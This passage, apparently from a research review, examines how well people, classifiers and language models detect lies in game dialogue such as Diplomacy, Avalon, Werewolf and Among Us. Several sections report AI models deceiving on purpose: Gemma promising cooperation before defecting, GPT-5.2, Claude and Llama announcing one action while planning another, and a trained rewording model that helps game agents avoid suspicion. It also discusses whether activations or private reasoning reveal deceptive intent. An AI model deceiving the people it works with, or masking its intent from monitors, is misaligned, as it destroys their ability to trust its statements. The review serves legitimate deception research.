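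The best evidence for verbal cues to deception comes from *Are computers effective lie detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015), which combined 44 studies that used software to measure a total of 79 cues. On average, liars showed more signs of mental effort, expressed more negative emotion, distanced themselves more from events and used fewer words for seeing, hearing and feeling, roughly as psychologists had predicted. Averaging over many studies should also reduce the effect of an artefact found in only one dataset, but it would not remove artefacts that many studies share.

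But the overall effect was small, and it varied with the kind of event, the liar's motivation and how much the two people interacted. Hauch and colleagues also found that liars did not sound more uncertain than honest people. If that holds in games, the hedging that Gemini detected everywhere in Among Us would be a poor reason to accuse anyone. The two sides of this dispute are compatible, because a weak average tendency that changes with the setting may leave no usable cue in a particular set of texts. On either view, the wording of a single message is a poor guide to whether a stranger is lying.

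### How well people detect lies

People are not much better than the classifiers. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without special training or equipment. In a typical experiment, each person judged 16 messages of about 52 seconds, half of them lies. On average, people judged 54% of messages correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

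Bond and DePaulo found that judges recognised 61% of truthful messages and 47% of lies. Levine, in *Deception Detection Accuracy*, calls people "truth-biased", meaning that they believe messages more often than they suspect them. This bias makes accuracy depend on the proportion of lies. At these rates, a judge would be right about 47% of the time if every message were a lie, and 60% of the time with the mix of truths and lies in the Diplomacy test games. Always answering "truth" in those games scores about 92%.

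The judges called 47% of lies and 39% of truths "lies", so they were only about 1.2 times as likely to say "lie" when the speaker was lying as when the speaker was telling the truth. With this likelihood ratio, their verdict is as weak a clue as the phrase in Anna's statements. Diplomacy players did better, accusing 20% of the lies and about 5.5% of the truths, a ratio of 3.7. They knew the other player and the state of the game, and had much more to go on than one message.

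Bond and DePaulo argue that people have some ability to detect lies, contrary to the common view that they have none. They calculate that the average difference between how honest truths and lies appear is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. This supports their claim that the ability exists, but an effect of that size can still be almost useless for judging one speaker.

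In another analysis by Bond and DePaulo, described in Science News' *Lie defectives*, experienced judges were no better at detecting lies than inexperienced ones. The best individual scores, around 75%, were no higher than luck would produce among so many people.

How much the liar has at stake might matter more. DeFaBel's writers had little to lose, and Velutharambath and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to police interviews or fraud. Bond and DePaulo found mixed evidence. In 20 studies that varied the speakers' motivation, lies were slightly easier to detect when speakers badly wanted to be believed. But across the whole literature, accuracy was about the same for motivated speakers (53.9%) as for unmotivated ones (53.4%). Motivated speakers also looked less honest, even when they were telling the truth.

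In 15 studies that varied preparation, people were worse at judging whether a message was honest when the speaker had had time to plan it. Players of written games like Diplomacy can plan every message and reread it from the victim's point of view before sending it.

When people do detect deception, they seem to rely largely on what the speaker says. In experiments that compared written transcripts with video alone, judges did better with the transcripts, which were not significantly worse than recordings with sound. But a transcript contains the speaker's story as well as their style, and a judge may notice that the story is implausible. In DeFaBel, believers and disbelievers defended the same claims, so plausibility offered little help in telling them apart.

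### A settled intent that the message barely shows

When neither people nor classifiers can find an aim in a text, the speaker may not yet have formed one. This is hard to rule out with human speakers, since a Diplomacy player who betrays an ally may have been sincere until the last moment. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) describes an experiment with language models in which the speaker's choice is recorded before the message is written.

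Two copies of Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. After choosing, each model wrote one sentence to its opponent. Some copies received a prompt saying that they might consider misleading the opponent, others received one saying that they didn't wish to deceive, and the rest received neither.

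The deceptive copies promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which they defected and 75% of those in which they cooperated. The promise was therefore about 1.2 times as common before a defection as before cooperation, which is close to complete pooling, where senders give the same message whatever they plan to do. One bit of information is enough to settle an even choice between two actions. Messages from the other two types carried about 0.5 bits about the sender's next action, and those from the deceptive type carried 0.02.

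Some promises ended in defection because the model had planned to defect, and others because a random device, which reversed one action in ten, reversed the model's choice to cooperate. In both cases, the opponent would see a promise followed by a defection. The researchers trained classifiers to tell the planned lies from the sincere promises and scored the classifiers by AUC.

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen lie a higher "lie" score than a randomly chosen sincere promise. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy would be a poor measure because the deceptive copies promised to cooperate in 1,261 rounds, and only 25 of these were sincere promises that the device reversed. A program that called every broken promise a lie would be right about 98% of the time, but its AUC would be 0.5 because it would give them all the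 same score.

| What the classifier used | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the model's private reasoning | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.65 |
| Text of the message | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Facts in the prompt, such as the record of play | 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Internal activations | 1.00 | Not given |

An AUC of 0.65 means that a typical lie outranks about 16 of the 25 sincere promises. The intervals are wide because there were so few sincere cases. When the researchers shuffled the labels of the activation data, so that there was nothing to learn, the AUC was 0.39 instead of 0.5. The score for message text is 0.15 from 0.5, only slightly further than the 0.11 for shuffled labels, so the messages may have contained even less evidence than 0.65 suggests.

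Tirapongprasert and colleagues recorded the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally on the way to its output, as it stated its action. A simple classifier then separated the two groups perfectly. They describe this as deceptive intent encoded inside the model. But the classifier may have detected the choice of action rather than any plan to lie about it. A model about to write "Defect" would be in a different internal state from one about to write "Cooperate" even if it never sent a message.

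The experiment shows that a definite intent can leave almost no trace in a message. The model had already made its choice when it wrote the promise, and the prompt for the message reminded it of that choice. An opponent who knew the choice could have told whether the promise was a lie, but the wording gave very little help. The private reasoning seemed to give no help either, though that test only counted words and pairs of words, and a careful reader might have found more.

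## What earlier messages, actions, voice and face add

To judge Austria's offer, Italy can look beyond its wording to Austria's earlier messages, the movements of Austria's armies and, if the two are playing in the same room, Austria's face. This evidence is useful only if a treacherous Austria would write, move or look different from a loyal one. The cleanest way to measure the benefit is to give the same judge the same messages with and without the extra evidence, but few researchers have done that.

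### Earlier messages and the balance of power

The Diplomacy study by Peskov and colleagues comes close to this design. They recruited players for 12 games, each of which could last a month. Players received at least $40 for finishing a game, with bonuses for winning and for telling the most successful lies. Besides the senders' own labels, the researchers recorded whether each recipient believed the message. Senders marked about 5% of messages as lies.

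The researchers trained their models on nine games, tuned them on one, and tested them on the other two. Their simplest neural network took one message at a time as input. Another also took the earlier messages between the two players. A third added the difference in power between them, measured in supply centres, so a message from an Italy with seven centres to a Germany with two gets a value of 5.

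| Judge | Lies caught, out of 207 | Messages accused | Lie F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network reading one message | About 22 | About 120 | 13.7 |
| Network with earlier messages | About 41 | About 220 | 19.2 |
| Network with earlier messages and power | 38 | About 157 | 20.9 |
| Human players | 42 | About 166 | 22.5 |

The entries marked "about" are calculated from the published F1 scores. The network caught nearly twice as many lies when it read the earlier messages, and about 19% of its accusations were right with or without them. Adding power made it more selective, and 24% of its accusations were then right, close to the players' 25%. But the 207 lies came from at most 14 players in two games, so the small gain from power could easily be due to chance.

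In one case, France told Austria "I am worried about a steamroller Russia Turkey alliance". Austria believed this, and the network that read only that message classified it as truthful. Nothing in the sentence is suspicious, since players often worry about alliances. The network that also read earlier messages identified it as a lie, apparently because it followed a question about whether Austria and Turkey were cooperating.

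The players and the best network mostly caught different lies. They caught 10 of the same lies, the network alone caught 28, the players alone caught 32, and both missed 137. Counting a message as a lie whenever either flagged it would have caught 70 lies and wrongly flagged 223 truthful messages, for a Lie F1 of 28.

Part of the reason is that the players and the network had different evidence. A player who reads "Don't believe Turkey, I said nothing of the sort" can ask Turkey, and players did well on lies that they could check like this. The network was given only the conversation between two players. It did better on long apologies and promises of lasting alliance, which players tended to believe.

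### Newer models on the same messages

Language models have struggled to beat the networks of 2020 on this task, even though those networks are primitive by current standards. In *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the rules, the state of the board and a season's conversation between two players, and asked which messages were lies. On 915 messages from one of the test games, GPT-4's Lie F1 was about 22, compared with 24.7 for the players who received the messages and 31.8 for the 2020 network. When GPT-4 commented on an older model's answers and then revised them, the score was about 30.

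In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the orders that Cicero expected the sender to give, in addition to the message and the board. On 1,000 messages, it flagged 55% of the lies and 45% of the truthful messages as lies. It was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to flag a lie as a truthful message, which is no better than people do when they judge a stranger from a short recording. Its Lie F1 was 16.1, compared with 20.7 for the 2020 network and 38.0 for a method that calculates what an offer is worth to each side.

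The board can help players detect only some lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the 842 lies in the collection and found that 286, about a third, concerned deceptive moves. A player can compare a promised move with the armies' positions, but the board is much less useful for checking an excuse or a declaration of friendship.

*PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reports a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for lies and truths) of 0.60. The players scored 0.58 in the original test games, so this is a small improvement at best. None of these later studies isolated the effect of context, because they didn't run the same model on the same messages without it. Their language models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are poor evidence of what the best current models could do.

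### More accusations or better ones

In *Looking Into The Past*, Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify 2,384 messages from games of Avalon as true or deceptive, first on their own and then with all the earlier messages from the same game. Accuracy rose from 37.8% to 69.5%, and they concluded that the earlier conversation improves detection.

Most of this improvement is illusory, because 82% of the messages are labelled "true" and a model can raise its accuracy just by calling fewer messages lies. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of lies and the share of truths that a model gets right, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. On this measure, Gemini scored 52.0% without the earlier messages and 52.5% with them.

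The two accuracy figures are enough to work out roughly what Gemini did:

| | Message alone | With earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| Lies it called deceptive | 74% | 26% |
| True messages it called deceptive | 70% | 21% |
| Lie F1 | 30 | 23 |

Without context, Gemini labelled nearly every message a lie. With context, it labelled far fewer messages as lies but was hardly any better at telling lies from truths. This change in how often it predicted a lie raised its accuracy and lowered its Lie F1 from 30. Even the score of 30 doesn't show skill at detecting lies, because a program that labelled every message a lie would also score about 30.

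The labels may also have hidden a benefit. The games come from *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), which labels types of deception only for evil players, so a good player who lies to protect Merlin would apparently count as truthful. Clay and colleagues say they themselves struggled to label the messages accurately.

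### Changes in a relationship

Earlier messages can also show how two people usually talk to each other, so that a change is easier to notice. To study this, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Diplomacy Betrayal Dataset*, paired 250 friendships that ended in betrayal with 250 that lasted. The friendships in each pair were nearly the same length and came at about the same stage of a game, so a model could not predict betrayal just from how long two players had been allies.

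For every message, the researchers recorded its length, the number of requests and how polite they were, and how many sentences were positive, neutral or negative. They also counted several kinds of words, including words about the future such as "next" and "later", which may indicate planning. They kept the two players' messages separate to compare the two allies in each season.

*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, a paper on these games, found that lasting friendships had a kind of balance, with both players using similar language. A sudden change in the balance of positive sentiment, politeness or talk about future plans was a sign that betrayal was near. A single message can't reveal such a change. Austria's cheerfulness might mean nothing in itself, but it would be more suspicious if Austria had been as gloomy as Italy until last season.

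This evidence is harder to fake than a single sentence, because a betrayer would have to keep up the usual tone while planning an attack and also match a partner whose tone may be changing. But the language may not reveal a plan. Niculae and colleagues matched the friendships by length and timing but not by position on the board, and a player whose armies are doing well might both become more cheerful and get a better opportunity to attack. They also selected the friendships so that half end in betrayal. A warning sign that works in their collection would produce more false alarms among players who betray each other less often.

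### Votes and quest results

Avalon's quests produce evidence that players cannot explain away. In the six-player version, two players are evil, so an observer starts with 15 possible pairs and a one-in-three probability that any given player is evil, like the villager in the game with Anna. Suppose that two players go on a quest and it fails. At least one of them must have sabotaged it, which leaves nine possible pairs. Each of the two belongs to five of those nine, so the probability that each is evil rises to 56%, while it falls to 22% for each player who stayed behind. A successful quest is much weaker evidence, because an evil player may let it succeed to win trust.

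Stepputtis and colleagues collected 20 such games to test whether language models could combine this evidence with conversation. Thirty people took part, and the games averaged 119 messages. The researchers gave each model the chat alone, the game state alone, or both. The game state was a written record of who went on each quest, how everyone had voted on the team, and whether the quest succeeded. A model received either the whole history or only the latest round plus its own earlier guesses about the players.

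Stepputtis and colleagues argue in *Avalon Dataset* that the game state gives further insight into who the players are. But they found that even the best models of the time, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, did not match human players.

Xu and colleagues later used the same collection to measure how much each kind of evidence helps. Their program rules out every assignment of roles that contradicts the public record, then gives more weight to assignments that fit what players say and how they vote. The score is the average probability that the program gives to a player's true role, from an outside observer's viewpoint.

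| Evidence | Probability given to the true role |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 27% |
| Quest results | 28% |
| Quest results and claims | 33% |
| Quest results, claims, votes and suspicions | 34% |
| Language model given the chat and public record | 14% |

Quest results seem to add almost nothing here, even though a failed quest has a large effect. One reason is that the score averages over all rounds, including early ones in which little has happened. Another is that the program must name the exact role, and a failed quest can't show whether an evil player is Morgana or the Assassin. Quest results would probably look more useful if the program only had to identify the evil side.

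How much a claim helps also depends on what the listener already knows. Percival, who is on the good side, knows that one of two players is Merlin and the other is the evil Morgana, but not which is which. Adding claims raised the score from 69% to 75% from Percival's viewpoint, but only from 63% to 65% from that of Merlin, who already knows who is evil.

The language model did worse than guessing, so it must have been confident about the wrong roles. Xu and colleagues then added the program's probabilities to its prompt, but the model did not use them well. Its score rose to no more than 19%, even though the probabilities alone could score up to 34%.

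### Gesture, face and voice

A transcript often leaves out things everyone in the room could see. If a Werewolf player says "you are lying", the words don't show whom the player is accusing, but a pointing hand might. Lee, Lai and colleagues built three tests around this problem in *Modeling Multimodal Social Interactions*. A model has to work out whom a speaker is addressing, whom "he" or "she" refers to, or which player's name the researchers have removed from a sentence.

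Lai and colleagues had assembled the videos for an earlier study. One part of the collection has 151 games of One Night Ultimate Werewolf from YouTube, with 20,832 utterances. The other has 40 more Werewolf games and eight games of Avalon. Lai and colleagues used words and pictures to predict persuasion strategies, such as declaring a role or questioning another player. But their method represented the scene as a whole, so it couldn't easily connect a gesture to the person who made it.

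The newer model tracks each player's body through the video. It takes the positions of the speaker's face, shoulders and arms, works out where the others are sitting relative to the speaker, and combines this with the surrounding conversation. Lee and colleagues report that the combination is effective on all three tasks. This makes sense, because people point and turn towards one another to be understood.

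Knowing whom a player accuses helps work out alliances, but it doesn't show whether the player believes the accusation, because a werewolf can point as clearly as a villager. Neither the experiment by Kang and colleagues nor the MISID results gave good evidence that pictures help with the harder task of judging whether an accusation is sincere.

There is less evidence about voice, but in the experiments that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, hearing a stranger added little to reading a transcript. A listener who knows the speaker well might learn more from their voice because they can notice when it changes, just as a change of tone in letters between old allies is more informative than a single letter from a stranger.

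### Deceiving by moving

Players of Among Us spend most of the game walking around, and an impostor has to deceive anyone watching. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of the game inside Minecraft for agents running on models that can process both images and text. Two impostors play against six crewmates. The agents move through rooms, kill or do tasks, and can speak only at meetings.

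After studying 48 games, the researchers listed 23 deceptive acts, 11 involving movement and 12 involving speech. A language model then labelled these acts in 192 games. About 60% of the labelled acts involved movement. The most common act was pretending to do a task, with 2,194 cases.

The model that did the labelling saw private notes explaining the purpose of each impostor's actions, for example that it was faking a task to look busy. A crewmate wouldn't see these notes, only someone standing at a task station, where an honest player might also stand. Movement, like speech, can therefore fail to distinguish impostors from honest players.

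Ahn and colleagues conclude that movement contributes more than speech to impostors' victories. The number of kills made while checking for witnesses correlated with winning at 0.43, and fleeing after a kill at 0.41. Among forms of speech, turning another player's words against them had the highest correlation, at 0.21, and inventing an alibi had a correlation of almost zero.

These figures don't show that movement is the better way to deceive. Impostors win when they are no longer outnumbered, so successful kills will correlate with winning whether or not the killer fooled anyone. Speech also had little chance to affect the result. The crew won 105 of the 192 games, but only seven by voting out both impostors and the other 98 by finishing their tasks.

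The impostors also seem to have talked very differently from those in Milkowski and Weninger's text-only games, who mostly equivocated. In the Minecraft games, about 1% of the deceptive acts that involved speech were equivocation and 92% were falsification. Ahn and colleagues suggest that impostors who can deceive by moving have less need to be vague. But the two studies used different models and definitions, and either difference could explain the reversal.

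In a small experiment in the same study, the researchers trained a crewmate, Qwen3.5-9B, on examples of correct votes and tested it in 16 games against impostors run by the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The share of impostors it voted out rose from 19% to 38%. Training it instead on all decisions from games the crew had won raised its win rate from 13% to 50% but left the share of impostors voted out at 19%, because it had mainly learned to finish its tasks. Each test had only 32 impostors, so the gain in detection amounts to six more ejections. The experiment also didn't compare crewmates who could see movement with crewmates who couldn't, so the value of watching people move remains unmeasured.

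### When extra evidence misleads

A channel can help only if the judge can perceive it. When Ahn and colleagues first let impostors see the game only from their own position, the impostors made no kills in ten games. In the main experiments, all players therefore also received a written map with everyone's last known position. They still needed the images, because agents with only the map couldn't play properly either. Players with both used the map to locate people and the images to judge things such as whether a witness was standing behind them.

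Extra evidence can also repeat what a judge already knows, as Anna's sixteenth "honestly" did. If a player's voice and face both show the same nervousness, a judge who counts them as two independent clues will be too confident that the player is hiding something, even when the player is innocent and only nervous about being accused.

More inputs also give models that learn from examples more chances to find accidental patterns. The nine training games of Diplomacy contain only 591 lies. Kuwar and colleagues found that a model with a detailed representation of the players' power had a macro F1 of 0.49, barely above the 0.48 for always answering "truth" in the original test games. They also describe a "slight F1 boost" from adding features such as pronouns and hedging to a model that used game information, but in their results the score fell from 0.547 to 0.545.

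In the Avalon study, Clay and colleagues saw something similar with ModernBERT, a smaller language model that they had trained on games of Mafia. Without earlier messages, it labelled every statement true, for an accuracy of 82.0%. With them, it labelled some statements false, and its accuracy fell to 72.7%. Its balanced accuracy was 50.0% in both cases, which is chance level.

A flaw in the measurement can also make added information look like a distraction. When Xu and colleagues had their program choose the single best assignment of roles in Mafia, it got 90% of the roles right using only the record of eliminations, but 76% when it also used votes and suspicions. With only the eliminations, however, the program gives every remaining assignment the same score, so its choice among them is arbitrary. An arbitrary choice should get about 70% of the roles right on average, which is the probability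 the program gives to the true roles. The 90% may therefore come from something like the order in which the program lists the assignments, and votes and suspicions may have helped.

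## Speakers who change tactics and groups with several hidden aims

A listener who combines evidence from many turns usually assumes that the speaker has wanted the same thing throughout. This may be false in a long game. An ally can decide to betray a partner, a deceiver can pursue an old aim in a new way, and the listeners' own suspicions can change which statements serve the speaker's aims.

### Changes of aim, tactic and incentive

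Suppose Italy asks Austria in spring, "Munich again?" Austria answers "Yes, I'll support you" and means it. Over the summer, Russia offers Austria a share of Italy's territory, and Austria's aim changes. In autumn Italy repeats the question and Austria gives the same answer. The promises Austria kept in earlier years are now evidence about its old aim.

In a game of Werewolf, Anna, a wolf, says "Ben is lying, let's vote him out." When someone asks how she can be so sure, she says, "Maybe I was hasty. What do we all think of David?" Anna still wants the village to eliminate a villager, but she has switched from an accusation to a question. A model that labels each turn separately might treat this as a change of mind.

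In another game, Ben announces that wolves always rush the vote. Anna was about to call for a vote, and now says "Let's hear from everyone first." So does Clara, a villager with good evidence against Anna, because she doesn't want to look like a wolf. Ben's remark has changed the incentives of honest and dishonest players alike. Rushing may have been a useful cue before he mentioned it, but it no longer is. (The rise in equivocation that Milkowski and Weninger attribute to growing suspicion would be another example, if it isn't just a result of longer games.)

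### Planned lies and changes of mind

In one game that Niculae and colleagues quote, Germany proposed a plan to its long-standing ally Austria, who replied "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through" and then immediately invaded Germany. The record doesn't show whether Austria was lying or changed its mind before the orders were due.

Researchers can ask a language model for its plan before it acts. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put five models in a group for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, read all the announcements and then acted. If a model announced something other than its plan and then carried out the plan, the researchers classified it as a planned lie. If it announced its plan but then did something else, they classified it as a change of mind.

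GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 each made 1,000 decisions in each of six games. The share of broken announcements ranged from 0% to 98.6%, and where it was highest, over 90% of the broken announcements were planned. The exception was GPT-5.2 in a game where at least one player must volunteer to pay a cost or everyone loses. Only 4.5% of its broken announcements there were planned, presumably because a model no longer needs to volunteer once it sees others offering to. Even a perfect lie detector would not have flagged most of those announcements, because GPT-5.2 was not planning to break them when it made them.

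The private plan is only text the model wrote, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, and it may not reflect what drives the model's choice. The prompts also reminded each model of its plan just before it acted, which may have made it less likely to depart from the plan.

The same experiment includes a clear case of players changing tactics while keeping the same aim. In the diner's dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each does better by ordering the expensive meal whatever the others do. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, about 90% of them announced the cheap meal in the first round, but all of them ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive meal, and the trust they reported in one another had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. A lie detector would have shown a large improvement, even though they ordered the expensive meal in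 every round.

A third explanation for a broken promise in Diplomacy is that the player made a mistake. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models play the game and found that four of them broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. Promises of military support were among the most frequently broken, at 66% to 76%. But the models also often wrote invalid support orders, so some of these broken promises may have been mistakes.

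A real cue can change direction as a betrayal approaches. Niculae and colleagues found that eventual betrayers were slightly more polite than their victims over the whole friendship, but became less polite just before attacking, while the victims became more polite. When an ally wrote longer messages, an eventual betrayal was more likely but an immediate one was less likely. A model using such cues identified friendships that would end in betrayal with 57% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 52%. When it had to pick out the last season before the final friendly act, its F1 score was 31 out of 100, compared with about 25 for predicting betrayal every season.

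### A player who wants to look guilty

Most hidden-role games have two sides, so anything that makes a player look guilty is a reason to vote against them. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) added a Jester, who wins only by being voted out. If that happens, the villagers and the wolves both lose. Each game had ten players: two wolves, a Jester, six villagers and a doctor, who could protect one player each night. No player had the role of seer.

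The Jester makes suspicious behaviour much harder to interpret. Suppose that 60% of wolves seem nervous, as do 10% of villagers (including the doctor), and that 30% of wolves contradict themselves but only 1% of villagers do. A Jester manages to do either in 90% of games. For a villager looking at the other nine players, the probabilities are:

| What a player does | Wolf, if there is no Jester | Wolf, if there is a Jester | Jester |
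|---|---|---|---|
| Seems nervous | 63% | 44% | 33% |
| Contradicts themselves | 90% | 38% | 58% |

In a game with two sides, stronger signs of guilt make it safer to vote against a player. Adding a Jester makes such a vote riskier, because wolves try hard not to contradict themselves, while the Jester does it on purpose. Villagers then need to know why a player looks guilty, which a suspicion score doesn't show. In Mittal's games, players rated how suspicious each statement seemed on a scale from 0 to 1. Wolves and Jesters both averaged between 0.65 and 0.81, compared with 0.22 to 0.51 for villagers and doctors.

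The wolves have an easier problem because they know who their partner is, so any other suspicious player must be either the Jester or an innocent villager. In this example, such a player who contradicts themselves is the Jester 93% of the time, so the wolf should vote for someone else.

Mittal ran 60 games with three models, and in each game a single model played every role. In half the games, the Jester could read notes on what had worked in earlier ones. The table shows how many of ten games each side won.

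| Model | Jester has notes | Jester | Villagers | Wolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The Jester won 55% of all 60 games, which is remarkable for one player against nine. Mittal's summary gives the share as 60% to 70%, but only four of the six rows fall in that range.

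Wolves run by GPT-4.1 helped vote out the Jester on the first day in 60% to 70% of their games, and immediately lost. Their instructions included a warning that a suspicious player might be the Jester. Wolves run by the other two models made this mistake in 20% to 40% of games. The villagers were also at fault, because eliminating a player took at least five votes and there were only two wolves.

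To check that the Jester was the cause, Mittal replaced it with an ordinary villager in more GPT-4.1 games. The villagers won all 11, compared with 35% of similar games with a Jester. This supports Mittal's explanation that the models vote for whoever looks guiltiest, regardless of that player's goal. The result also shows that GPT-4.1 played the wolves badly. By Migdał's formula, villagers voting at random would win only about 30% of such games (ignoring the doctor), so these wolves must have been revealing their role. All three models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, which might avoid the voting mistake.

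Mittal then had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the transcripts and name each player's role. It recognised the Jester 25.1% of the time. Mittal treats this as chance because there are four roles, and concludes that nothing in the transcripts separates a Jester from a wolf. But only one player in ten is the Jester, so a judge who guessed roles in proportion to their numbers would recognise the Jester 10% of the time. DeepSeek may have found some sign of the Jester in the transcripts, and a better judge might find more.

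The notes show how a speaker can learn from its listeners' suspicions. About 71% of DeepSeek's lessons were about imitating a wolf, compared with 2% or less for the other models, and its Jester went from three wins in ten games to seven. That difference could easily be luck. A larger GPT-4.1 experiment, with about 30 games in each condition and roles shuffled between players, provides better evidence that the notes helped, as the Jester's win rate rose from 63% to 93%.

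### Reputation in repeated games of Avalon

People often play hidden-role games with the same friends and remember who fooled them last time. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, gave language models a similar memory. Five players, all run by GPT-5.1, played 50 consecutive games of Avalon with new random roles each time. After every game, they learned everyone's role and wrote notes on one another, which they could read in later games.

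In their notes, players described the same player differently depending on which side he had been on. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. They called him "subtle" 16 times when he was evil and 12 times when he was good, although he would have been good more often. But the players wrote these notes after learning the roles, so the descriptions may reflect hindsight. They don't show that anyone could tell a subtle Bob from a straightforward one during the game.

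The players did use what they remembered, referring to past games 105 times in their discussions. They also seemed to trust some players more than others. Ellawela ranked the players by how many favourable words the notes contained after 20 games. In the remaining games, the top two got 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 that the bottom two got. The gap was 38% without the places that leaders gave themselves.

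This trust had no sound basis. The game dealt the roles at random, so a player who had been honest for 20 games was as likely as anyone to be evil in the next. A player's good reputation could help the others only if they used it to notice changes in behaviour, such as a usually straightforward player becoming subtle. Some players saw the danger. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had become evil.

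Reputation may not explain the difference in team places, because Ellawela compared the players with one another and not with a group that had no memory. Alice, who had the best reputation, might have been chosen more often because her name came first in a list.

It is harder to establish whether deceivers exploited the trust. They tried to earn it within a game by letting early quests succeed, then sabotaged later ones. GPT-5.1 did this in 9 of 12 games when it had more time to reason, in none of six comparable games with little reasoning, and in 36% of 76 other games. But memory doesn't seem to have helped the evil side win. Across groups of five to ten players, evil won 67% of 60 games with memory and 80% of 60 without, a difference small enough to be chance.

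Memory may affect the kind of deception more than the amount. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what models in a sustainability game said they would do next with what they did. When the models could remember their neighbours' behaviour, the overall rate of false declarations stayed about the same, but direct betrayals became rarer. Betrayals were already at most about 2% of declarations, so a record of past betrayals would have left out nearly all the false declarations.

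### Speech fitted to its listeners

A speaker can also learn in advance how listeners are likely to react. In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reword a player's statements so that the next speaker would be more likely to give a helpful reply. They added it to existing game-playing agents and ran 500 games each of Werewolf, Avalon and One Night Ultimate Werewolf, with a random mix of agents in every game.

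The largest gains came on Avalon's evil side, where the rewording raised a basic agent's win rate from 16.0% to 30.9% and the strongest existing agent's from 27.0% to 35.2%. It also helped honest players. In Werewolf, the win rate for villagers using the basic agent rose from 17.5% to 22.6%. The rewording did not help the basic agent as a werewolf in One Night, where its win rate was 40.0% before and 39.6% after.

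Zhang and colleagues also recruited 16 people, who each played five games of Werewolf with six AI players. The rewording reduced the average number of votes the human player cast against the basic agent from 1.58 to 1.08 per game, and against the strongest agent from 0.54 to 0.39. Because these averages combine games in which the agent was a wolf with games in which it was a villager, they show that the agents attracted less suspicion overall, but not whether the wolves hid better.

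The model was trained with a simulated listener, but the benefit carried over to people and to games run by models that had supplied none of the training data. It had apparently learned what persuades listeners in general rather than how to handle one person. A speaker who knew a particular victim's habits might do even better. A trained speaker may lack cues that give away an untrained one.

### Recorded conversations and live ones

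Nearly all the tests of detectors described so far use recordings of finished conversations. The recorded speakers did react to suspicion, so these tests can check whether a model notices Anna retreating from her accusation. But the speakers were reacting to the other players, not to the detector. If wolves in a set of recordings rush the vote five times as often as villagers, a detector that relies on this will get the same good score on every run. Against live players who had heard about the detector, it might work for only one game, because wolves could then stop rushing the vote.

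A detector working from a recording also cannot ask the speaker questions. *RogueAI* (2026) analyses 415 sessions in which people questioned AI agents. The deceptive agent asked questions back three times as often as the truthful one (0.36 per answer, against 0.12). Someone reading the transcript can count these deflections. The person in the conversation can also repeat the original question, but a test on fixed transcripts does not measure that.

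Showing a recording one turn at a time solves only part of the problem. For *Beyond Detection* (2026), Xu, Zafar and colleagues wrote 300 conversations about renting a home, 240 of them scams, and gave them to five models both turn by turn and as complete transcripts. The models had to decide whether to warn the user and to say what was wrong, for example that the supposed agent had no right to let the property. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified what was wrong in 81% of scams when it read turn by turn and in 63% when it read the whole transcript. GPT-4o did better with the whole transcript, at 50%, than turn by turn, at 34%.

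The turn-by-turn version gave the models several chances to answer and let them see their own earlier replies, so reading the conversation as it unfolds doesn't fully explain the gap. The scammer's messages were also fixed. If the model advised the user to verify the agent's identity, a real scammer might have produced a forged document or given up, but the scripted messages continued unchanged.

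Fixing the messages gave every model the same evidence, so a difference in their scores couldn't come from one of them facing a cleverer scammer. It also let the researchers change one thing at a time. They wrote each scam in three styles, from openly suspicious to reassuring, and Claude scored 81.3% in all three. Llama 3.1 8B intervened in 32.5% of the openly suspicious scams but only 17.5% of the neutral ones, which suggests that it was reacting partly to the wording. In live conversations, other things would have changed along with the wording. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, similarly defends static tests because they can isolate a risk from the "confounding dynamics" of interaction.

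Live play gives up much of this control. Two detectors that take part in different games see different evidence, and one may get better evidence only because it asked better questions. Opponents may also improve alongside a detector, as the impostors probably did in the experiments by Kopparapu and colleagues, so that a better detector catches no more of them than before. Win rates don't measure detection alone, because players can win for unrelated reasons.

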